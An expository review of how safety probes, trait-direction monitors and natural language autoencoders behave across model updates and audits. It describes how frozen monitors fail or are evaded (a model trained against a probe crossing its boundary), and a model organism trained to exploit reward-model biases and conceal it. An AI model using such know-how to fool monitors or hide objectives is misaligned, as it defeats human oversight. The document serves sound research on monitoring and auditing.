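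Reruns also take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours, so a developer may have only one run of a large model to examine. Recording the seed isn't enough to reproduce a run exactly. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, starting weights and data order, the three resulting models correlated at only 0.844 on average, because small differences in how GPUs carry out calculations accumulate over training. Another auditor who wants to check a finding about a particular snapshot therefore needs its saved weights.

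## Probes used on a later version of the model

An auditor who knows in advance which property to look for doesn't need a dictionary. She can collect labelled examples, fit a linear probe to one snapshot of the target model, and apply it unchanged to later snapshots. The probe isn't retrained, so it stays the same across snapshots, and there are no latents to match. Fitting a new probe each time takes more work. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) assumes that every new model needs its own probe, which means new labels and another choice of design.

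A probe trained on one version of a model works on a later version only if its direction still separates the two classes and its threshold is still in the right place. Tests from 2026 suggest that the direction often still separates the classes, but that the threshold often needs to be reset.

### Why two probes differ

Most safety probes use logistic regression. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, use a regularised version, which minimises

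$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a standardised activation and $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on its label. The first term keeps the weights small, and $C$ sets how much the fit to the labels counts. The problem is convex, so the starting weights don't affect the solution. A mean-difference probe involves no optimisation at all. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples, subtracts the average of the negative ones, and uses the result as $w$.

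When a paper reports a linear probe over several seeds, the seed usually determines which examples the probe is trained on. In Duan (2026), *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, each of five seeds selects a different 85% of the training examples. Each of Shire and Kim's seeds holds out a different fifth.

Unsupervised probes do depend on their starting weights. Contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues, looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values, without using any labels. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of truth that the probe assigns to the two, the loss is

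$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

A probe has a loss of zero if it confidently classifies every statement correctly or confidently gets every one wrong. The loss is also non-convex, and researchers had reported by 2023 that the result varied with the random seed.

For supervised probes, the number of training examples matters much more. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models with between 32 and a million labels. For one design, which judged whether statements were true from the activations of Qwen2.5 models, they fitted this formula:

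$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

$E$ is 1 minus the AUROC, $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters, $D$ is the number of labels, and $B$ is 3,400. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.61 with 500 labels and 0.86 with 10,000. The formula's typical error is 0.03, much smaller than that difference, so an auditor with 500 labels could easily conclude that the model doesn't represent a property that a larger sample would reveal.

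The layer and the choice of tokens can have an equally large effect. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested mean-difference probes on six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In Nemotron3-49B, a probe on the last token separated evaluation from deployment prompts with an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers, but was near chance in later layers. The same kind of score, averaged over all tokens, also separated the prompts in the middle layers. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), six probes for evaluation awareness, built in different ways, had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829 on one benchmark.

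### Whether the direction still works

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) is the most direct test of reuse. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, using 450 prompts from XSTest. This dataset uses alarming words in both safe and unsafe prompts, such as "kill" in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its larger R1 model.

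The probes' AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models, and it changed by −0.011 to +0.027 when they were reused on the successors. On a second set of prompts, from OR-Bench, the change was −0.015 to +0.053. Probes that Tsatsos fitted to the successors scored only 0.006 to 0.033 higher on XSTest than the reused probes.

Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If both classes were spread equally in every direction and a rotation by $\theta$ were the only change, a reused probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them. For the reasoning models this predicts 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Only movement along $w$ changes a probe's score, so part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect it. An auditor can't tell from the angle alone whether a probe still works.

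Duan's results are less favourable. They cover probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusal, on two chat models and after twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, hardly affected the probes, with a median AUROC loss of at most 0.006. After LoRA fine-tuning, the median loss was 0.037, and 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05. Losses also varied with the property probed. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for refusal.

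Layer choice may explain some of the disagreement. Duan pooled results from six fixed layers, while Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the training data. Shire and Kim also selected a layer. At the selected layer, AUROC changed by at most 0.006 across 18 comparisons, but at other layers it fell by as much as 0.106. They do not explain why their LoRA runs did less damage than Duan's, because the models, data, tasks and amount of training all differed.

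In most cases where Duan's frozen probes failed, the model still carried the information. When he retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A frozen probe's failure to detect a property is therefore poor evidence that the model has stopped representing it.

The stage of training also matters. Heidari and colleagues refitted their probe at four stages of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish intermediate snapshots. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reasoning training were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found the same timing in OLMo-2 for a property unrelated to safety, with probe accuracy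 rising from 0.787 to 0.953 at supervised fine-tuning and then levelling off. So a probe fitted after supervised fine-tuning is probably safer to reuse than one fitted on the base model.

Related fine-tuned models can also share a direction. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fitted probes for harmful behaviour on each of six such models and tested them on the other five. The probes did better than chance in all 30 combinations.

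These results concern models that were not trained to evade the probe. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a model trained against a frozen probe can shift its activations across the probe's decision boundary while a refitted probe still detects harmfulness. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) showed that a fixed probe can give the same verdict on a model and a less safe version derived from it.

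### Whether the threshold still works

Suppose a deception probe gives honest transcripts scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and deceptive ones scores with a mean of 3 and the same spread, both normally distributed. A threshold of 2.33 then produces 1% false alarms and detects 75% of the deceptive transcripts. Fine-tuning might now lower every score by 0.5, or rotate the direction that separates the two groups:

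| | Threshold | False alarms | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original snapshot | 2.33 | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| All scores 0.5 lower | 2.33 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.98 |
| All scores 0.5 lower, recalibrated | 1.83 | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Direction rotated by 30°, recalibrated | 2.33 | 1.0% | 61% | 0.97 |
| Direction rotated by 60°, recalibrated | 2.33 | 1.0% | 20% | 0.86 |

If every score falls by the same amount, the order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same and a new threshold fully restores the probe's performance. If the direction that separates the two groups rotates, the groups overlap more along the old direction. The auditor can then restore the false-alarm rate with a new threshold, but she needs a new direction to restore the detection rate.

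The shift alone could produce a false safety finding. If 10% of transcripts are deceptive both before and after fine-tuning, the frozen probe flags 8.4% of all transcripts before and 5.9% after. The auditor would report that deception had fallen by almost a third, although the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

Shire and Kim fitted probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold for 1% false alarms, and kept the probes and thresholds fixed through 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the first group of nine comparisons, mostly between a base model and its chat version, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight. In the second group, mostly between versions that already had post-training, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain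 the whole difference.

The largest increase in the false-alarm rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%, between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B v0.1, while the AUROC fell by just 0.006. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the chat model, the false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth and the detection rate fell from 74% to 37%. The AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.973, so an auditor who checked only the AUROC would have concluded that the probe still worked. This was the only one of the 18 comparisons in which the probe flagged so much less than before.

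Real updates change the spread of the scores as well as their mean. Shire and Kim modelled each update as a change in the mean and standard deviation of benign scores. In the second group, using both predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons across layers, compared with 73.0% using the mean alone.

Recalibration needs no new labels. The auditor runs stored benign prompts through the new snapshot and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 prompts, this brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in the first group. Detection didn't always recover fully. For the Mistral base and chat pair, it was 35% after recalibration, compared with 40% before the update. With 1,000 prompts, the new threshold also lies near the tenth-highest score, so it depends on very few of them.

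Safety training may disrupt probes more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on ordinary instructions and, separately, on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. By their measure, the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than five times as much after safety training as after ordinary training. At the worst layer after 25 steps, the rate was 21 times its target with safety data and 1.6 times with ordinary instructions. They ran each kind of training only once, but the result suggests that a frozen probe may be unreliable for comparing a model before and after safety training.

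Realigning the activations is another repair that needs no labels. The researcher runs the same prompts through both snapshots, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In Duan's test, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or exceeded 0.70. But when Shire and Kim fitted the map by ridge regression, the false-alarm rate remained off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine comparisons of each group, so an auditor who realigns the activations still has to check the threshold.

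Thresholds can fail on new text even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Probes can also fail on longer texts. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Kramár and colleagues trained ordinary probes on short texts, and these missed 99% of attacks in long texts because averaging over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. Their best probe design missed 3%.

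### Fixed trait directions during fine-tuning

A developer could also use fixed directions to follow a model while it is being fine-tuned. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tests this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of human correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each one, the researchers wrote five system prompts that express the trait and five that contradict it, combined each with 30 questions, and took the difference between the average activations. They did this only before fine-tuning. At each later snapshot $k$, they measured movement along direction $d_t$ as

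$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over the 115 neutral prompts. For each model, a regression trained on four fine-tuning datasets converts the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The researchers call a snapshot dangerous if the rate measured by a language model judge exceeds 6%.

They tested the monitor on 468 snapshots from 36 runs with three other datasets. Of these snapshots, 217 were dangerous.

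| Input | Type of regression | Dangerous snapshots missed | Safe snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven trait directions | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Size of the average shift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE with 256 latents | Ridge | 31.8% | 19.9% |

The SAE result shown is the best of several variants. It is weak evidence against SAEs in general, because 256 latents is very few and the researchers chose the traits, but not the latents, for their relevance to alignment. Relevance evidently helps, since the monitor missed 43.9% of dangerous snapshots when it used seven random directions. The choice of regression also matters. With the same seven numbers, the random forest missed 4 dangerous snapshots and ridge regression missed 36.

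Further tests suggest that the monitor detects more than how much fine-tuning changes a model. The researchers fine-tuned each model on either dangerous or harmless advice in answer to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, harmless training moved the activations along the trait directions 72% as far as dangerous training did. Even so, across the four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous snapshots and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

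But it gives little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% line in four runs, at the same snapshot in 16, and later in four. It would mainly be useful for deciding when to run a behavioural test, which takes more resources.

The monitor also has to be recalibrated when the type of training changes. The researchers calibrated it on LoRA runs and applied it to full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. The AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold the monitor missed more than 21% of dangerous snapshots. Shire and Kim found the same pattern in released models. On the larger Qwen 14B, a random forest trained on the other models missed every dangerous snapshot, and one trained on Qwen 14B's own runs missed 16.4%. When fine-tuning started from a model that was already misaligned, the monitor was unreliable even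 after recalibration.

A direction may not measure only the trait it is named after. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) found that, in five Llama and Qwen models, the subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour. Movement along a "harmlessness" direction could therefore reflect general learning. The trait-space researchers treat their seven directions as joint coordinates and don't claim that each measures its trait separately. Joint coordinates are enough for predicting misalignment, but they wouldn't support a finding that a particular snapshot had become less honest.

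### Confounds in the training examples

Probes are more reproducible than SAEs, since two auditors with the same snapshot, examples and settings will get the same logistic probe. But this also means auditors can't find out that a probe has learned the wrong property by refitting it with another seed. If all the test prompts in its training data are multiple-choice questions and all the deployment prompts are casual chat, every refit will produce a probe that detects multiple-choice questions.

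*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that standard probes classified more than 94% of benchmark-style prompts as evaluations at every layer tested, even when the context was deployment. Probes trained on paired examples, in which format no longer predicted context, learned to distinguish evaluation from deployment.

This bears on the finding by Heidari and colleagues that evaluation awareness becomes easier to detect after supervised fine-tuning. Their training pairs differ only in whether the model is told that it is talking to a real user or an AI evaluator, which avoids the problem during training. But they tested the probe on real conversations and benchmark questions, which also differ in format, so part of the increase could come from the model distinguishing formats more clearly. The probe's scores were also only weakly related to whether the model mentioned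 being tested (the rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model). But adding the probe's direction to the activations made the four models they steered mention being tested more often, which is better evidence that the direction is related to evaluation.

Testing a probe on a single dataset can lead an auditor to trust one that fails on other data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared ten probes by how well they predicted a marker that a purpose-built model emits. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. A different probe scored 0.931 on one benchmark but below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, on another.

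Tsatsos compared the probes for harmful requests with classifiers that saw only the text. On XSTest, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text classifier's, so they were detecting more than alarming words. On OR-Bench, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, and 38% to 68% when he moved them to the reasoning models. If probes flag more requests after a model update, the increase could therefore come from harmless prompts.

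The evidence on deception probes is mixed. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests probes on ten deception datasets and concludes that they detect intent rather than specific content. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found that their probes on Llama 3.1 8B heavily weighted surface features of the training data. Yoo and Skapars then used a language model to select the main directions of variation in the activations that seemed to reflect deception more generally, and trained probes on only those. This closed 78% of the gap to their best-case benchmark on an insider trading dataset, but only 25% on a sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) dataset.

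*Rift* (2026) reports that deception probes transferred between model families with an average AUROC of 0.933, although the transfer depended partly on prompt structure. Transfer to another model therefore does not prove that a probe detects deception, because both models may represent the same confound. A stronger check is to fit a second probe on examples that other people wrote in a different format, and compare the two probes' results on the same snapshot.

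## Natural language autoencoders read at different points of their training

A probe can detect only a property that someone has labeled. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for might prefer a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in English. But the description of the same activation changes as the NLA trains, so the auditor has to decide which NLA checkpoint to use.

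### How an NLA learns to describe activations

An NLA has two halves. The activation verbalizer writes the text, called an explanation, and the activation reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation. Both start as copies of the target model.

The researcher gives the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with one token's embedding replaced by the activation. The verbalizer doesn't receive the passage that the target model was processing. An unmodified copy of the target model has never been trained on such an input and produces nonsense.

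Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each passage and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. They use supervised training to teach the verbalizer to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. The FVE after the warm start is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Claude has no access to the activation, so its lists are guesses about what the activation contains.

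Reinforcement learning follows, and it makes no use of Claude's lists. It minimises the reconstruction error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\,\big\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|_2^2$$

where $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is an explanation sampled from the verbalizer AV, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. For the verbalizer, the researchers sample several explanations of the same activation and make those with below-average error more likely. If four explanations lead to errors of 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.40, the average is 0.35 and training favours the first two. An extra penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it was after the warm start. By the end of this stage, the FVE is 0.6 to 0.8.

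FVE keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of steps, so researchers must choose when to stop training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, follows the same recipe on Qwen3-8B and stops training its baseline after 500 iterations of reinforcement learning.

The loss does not require explanations to be true, or even readable. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while their FVE went up.

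### A hidden objective at different checkpoints and layers

A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in its reward model shows how much the choice of tool checkpoint can matter. A reward model scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic first trained this version on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. The documents attributed the biases to an invented University of Oxford study. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases outside the 47, which suggests that it was pursuing high scores in general and had not just learned 47 separate habits.

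Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for this model on generic text. They gave the model nine prompts, ranging from a question about its hidden goal to a request for an omelette recipe, and took the activation at the token that marks the start of its reply. They counted terms related to the exploitation of reward models in the NLA's explanations of these activations. These terms generally became more common over the NLA's training, and some explanations named the Oxford study. The count also spiked about halfway through training, for reasons the researchers don't understand. They suggest that the spike could be noise in the word count, or that an NLA's recall of any single concept doesn't improve steadily.

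The layer mattered too. This NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, while NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but did not mention reward models.

An auditor would have had only one of these tools. These are the conclusions she might have drawn:

| Layer and tool checkpoint | Explanations | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Near the middle, early | Few mentions of reward models | The model has some odd habits with no known common cause |
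| Near the middle, at the spike | Many mentions | The model is probably pursuing a hidden objective |
| Near the middle, soon after the spike | Fewer mentions | There may be an objective, or the NLA may be inventing one |
| Near the middle, final | More mentions than early on | A hidden objective is worth testing for |
| Two-thirds through | Particular biases only | The model has several separate faults |

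The target model is the same in every row. The conclusion in the bottom row could do the most harm, because a developer might train away the chocolate and the other visible habits but leave the objective in place. The spike could also lead the auditor to report falsely that the objective had weakened, if she read one target snapshot with the NLA from the spike and a later snapshot with an NLA from just after the spike.

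The usual ways of choosing a checkpoint and layer would not have helped the auditor. Choosing by FVE would have selected the final checkpoint over the one at the spike. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main tests of informativeness, the NLAs read two-thirds of the way through the model, and the NLAs they released for open models read at about the same depth. They chose an earlier layer for this audit because previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no such hint, and would have missed the objective by reading at the standard depth.

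The NLA's mentions of reward models seem to depend at least partly on the activation, and not only on the NLA having started as a copy of the altered model. The NLAs at the later layer presumably had the same starting weights, but they didn't mention reward models.

### Auditing agents with and without an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA helps in a full investigation by giving the altered model to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could question the model and use various tools before submitting a report. It succeeded if the report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

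Anthropic's introductory post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the model's training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's explanations of the reply, and found the habit described there as a known reward-model bias.

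That is a large improvement, but a failed audit is still weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has one, and her agent finds a real one 13% of the time and never reports a false one. One failed audit then lowers her estimate only to about 47%. She would need 22 independent runs for a 95% chance of finding a real objective at least once. In practice, she would also have to recognise the correct report among 21 wrong ones.

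The NLA raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining data, because they could find the synthetic documents almost at once by searching for "reward model". These agents did better than the ones with all the data, because the agents with all the data assumed that the misbehaviour came from later training and mostly searched there. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. It mainly helped them connect the habits to their common cause.

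SAEs did not reliably help in any of these conditions, although they had helped an earlier auditing agent on the same model. That agent succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the synthetic documents and failed with one whose data did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that SAE latents represent concepts that occur often and directly in the training data, and an idea such as "known biases of reward models" rarely appears in generic text. The second is that the agent may have found the incriminating documents themselves by looking up the strongest examples of latents that fire on them.

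This kind of SAE is useful to a developer who has the incriminating data and happens to train the SAE on it. An outside auditor may not have access to the data, and in a real model there may be no single set of documents to find. The success rates of the old and new agents are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed the underlying model, the software around it and the grading. The new grading rules give more credit for evidence from a model's internal state, which is the kind of evidence an NLA supplies.

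### What changes during training

Outside the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored successive checkpoints of NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They found these trends during reinforcement learning:

| Property | Trend |
|---|---|
| Informativeness, on five tests with known answers | Improves |
| Writing quality | Declines steadily |
| Rate of false claims about the input text | Roughly flat |
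| Loss of FVE when someone paraphrases or translates the explanation | Small, and does not grow |
| Accuracy of question-answering versions | No steady trend |

The gains in informativeness were sometimes small, as on one test where the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%. This NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tests. The comparison is rough because the three target models differ in ability, but it does not support ranking NLAs of different models by FVE.

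Later checkpoints are more informative overall, but their individual claims are no more reliable. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about the theme of the input text were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% about finer details. Given a passage on Korean history, for example, the NLA might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens. True claims recurred more often than false ones.

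The decline in writing quality depends partly on the reward. The verbalizer's reward included a logarithm of the reconstruction error, and in informal experiments without the logarithm, the writing was much better at the same FVE. But training converged more slowly, and one measure of informativeness fell slightly. Two NLAs with equal FVE can therefore differ in how readable their text is.

An auditor might prefer to ask direct questions, such as whether the model is aware of being evaluated. The researchers took the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four points in its training and fine-tuned each version to answer questions about activations. All four did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 that had only the question-answering training. But more reinforcement learning didn't consistently help, and the version from the warm start sometimes beat later ones, so the best checkpoint for reading free descriptions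 may not be the best for answering questions. Simply rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction, so a smaller difference between two checkpoints might disappear if the auditor phrased the question differently.

### A warm start made of false statements

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B changed Claude's initial guesses to test whether they still affect an NLA's explanations after reinforcement learning. For the control NLA, Claude described each passage as usual, and for the other, it wrote false statements related to the passage. Both NLAs then went through the same reinforcement learning, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged their claims about 1,000 new passages. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the passage.

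| | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false warm start reached almost the same FVE, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. An auditor who compared only the FVEs would have judged the two tools equally good.

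Reinforcement learning did remove content that was merely useless. When every description in the warm start ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the NLA's explanations within 100 iterations. The 150-token limit probably explains this, since a sentence that never varies takes up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement can survive if it varies consistently with the activation.

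Correct information about the last token may also explain much of the reconstruction. Even when Claude had to write false statements, it nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The text can therefore allow a good reconstruction even if it is wrong about nearly everything except the last token.

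The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for it. A real audit would not deliberately start from false descriptions, but Claude's ordinary guesses about a model's internal state may contain subtler errors, and this result gives little reason to expect reinforcement learning to correct them. Even in the control, the share of plausible claims fell by almost two-thirds during training, so the flat trend in the Claude NLAs may not hold for NLAs of small open models.

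### Whether good reconstruction is evidence of truth

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. For an explanation $z$ and a claim $c$ within it, he changed only that claim to a false alternative, giving $z_{\neg c}$, and measured

$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is reconstruction quality, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. If changing "Paris" to "Lyon" lowers the quality from 0.84 to 0.83, the reconstruction hardly depends on the city, and the verbalizer's training gives it little reason to name the right one.

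Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims made by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and only 2.1% of the changes lowered the reconstruction quality by more than 0.05. This figure is a lower bound. In a related control, the reconstructor recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test were no more sensitive than that, the true share might be 7% or 8%, which would still be low. Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the general meaning of the input. He also found that probes recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than general meaning, so the verbalizer may often supply details that the activation doesn't contain.

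The second problem Dingeto describes is a private code. For example, a verbalizer might write "the box is red" whenever the box contains a mirror, and the reconstructor might learn to interpret "red" that way. The reconstruction would then depend on a false statement. In small synthetic set-ups with known facts, such codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims continued to affect it.

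Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, and found little sign of them. This is good evidence against codes in the choice or order of words, but much weaker evidence against codes made of false statements, because a paraphrase that turns "the box is red" into "the box has a red colour" leaves such a code intact. Dingeto has shown codes of this second kind only in toy models, so it is not yet known whether full-size NLAs develop them. An auditor could check by training a second reconstructor.

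In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the problem would remain even if most claims about the input were true. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, so the second could be false without making the reconstruction worse. Safety findings usually depend on claims of the second sort, about what the model is doing.

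There is some evidence that true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, reconstruction worsened more on average if the claim was true. But deleting false claims related to the topic also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right topic, with truth as a by-product. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test provides no direct evidence about claims that describe the model's reasoning.

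Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on reconstruction alone, and their best evidence comes from checking explanations by other means:

- At the end of a line of verse, the explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rhyme to "mouse" in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The intended change of rhyme occurred about half the time.
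- When early snapshots of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the explanations referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the switch. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers.
- Opus 4.6 once ignored a calculator tool that had been rigged to return 492, and reported the correct answer, 491. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand. An analysis based on SAE features supported this.

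In each case, a separate method could have contradicted the explanation but didn't. This shows that NLAs can suggest correct hypotheses about a model's reasoning. It doesn't show how often they do, because the researchers selected these case studies. The hidden-objective audit is stronger evidence in one respect, because the researchers knew the answer in advance.

Independent checks are hardest to find for the claims where auditors most need them, such as those about evaluation awareness and hidden objectives. The NLA's measure of evaluation awareness rises and falls as expected when researchers make a test look more or less realistic, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it would do the same if it were tracking a representation of artificial-looking prompts. For hidden objectives, researchers have a known answer to check against only when someone has planted the objective.

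### NLAs on fine-tuned versions of a model

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute, so developers and auditors have good reason to reuse one on later versions of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions, but say they didn't study it carefully.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) did so for the four released NLAs. It used 20 LoRA fine-tunes of each target model, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The table gives the average change in FVE from the original model to its fine-tuned versions.

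| Target model | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.075 | −0.309 |

For three of the models, reconstruction got no worse or only slightly worse. Llama's large loss occurred on prompts related to its fine-tuning, which an auditor would care about most. Measuring FVE on neutral text would have missed most of this loss. Heavier further training can make an NLA useless. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on over 5.5 trillion more tokens, mostly code, and changed so much that the original NLA no longer worked on it.

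Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the explanations include what the fine-tuning added. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues tested this on 12 models from the same secret-word family in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without further training, the NLAs named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

A verbalizer might do this by guessing from the text. To rule that out, Torrielli and colleagues gave models with different secret words identical prompts that contained none of those words. The explanations included the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations. This is some of the clearest evidence that an NLA can find information that fine-tuning added and the model withholds, although a single secret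 word is much simpler than a hidden objective.

The same control can expose an NLA's bias toward particular words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the NLA describe the difference. For most models, the NLA named the correct secret word far more often than the other words, but it mentioned "book" for nearly all of them. An auditor who had examined only the model whose secret word was "book" would have overestimated how well the NLA works.

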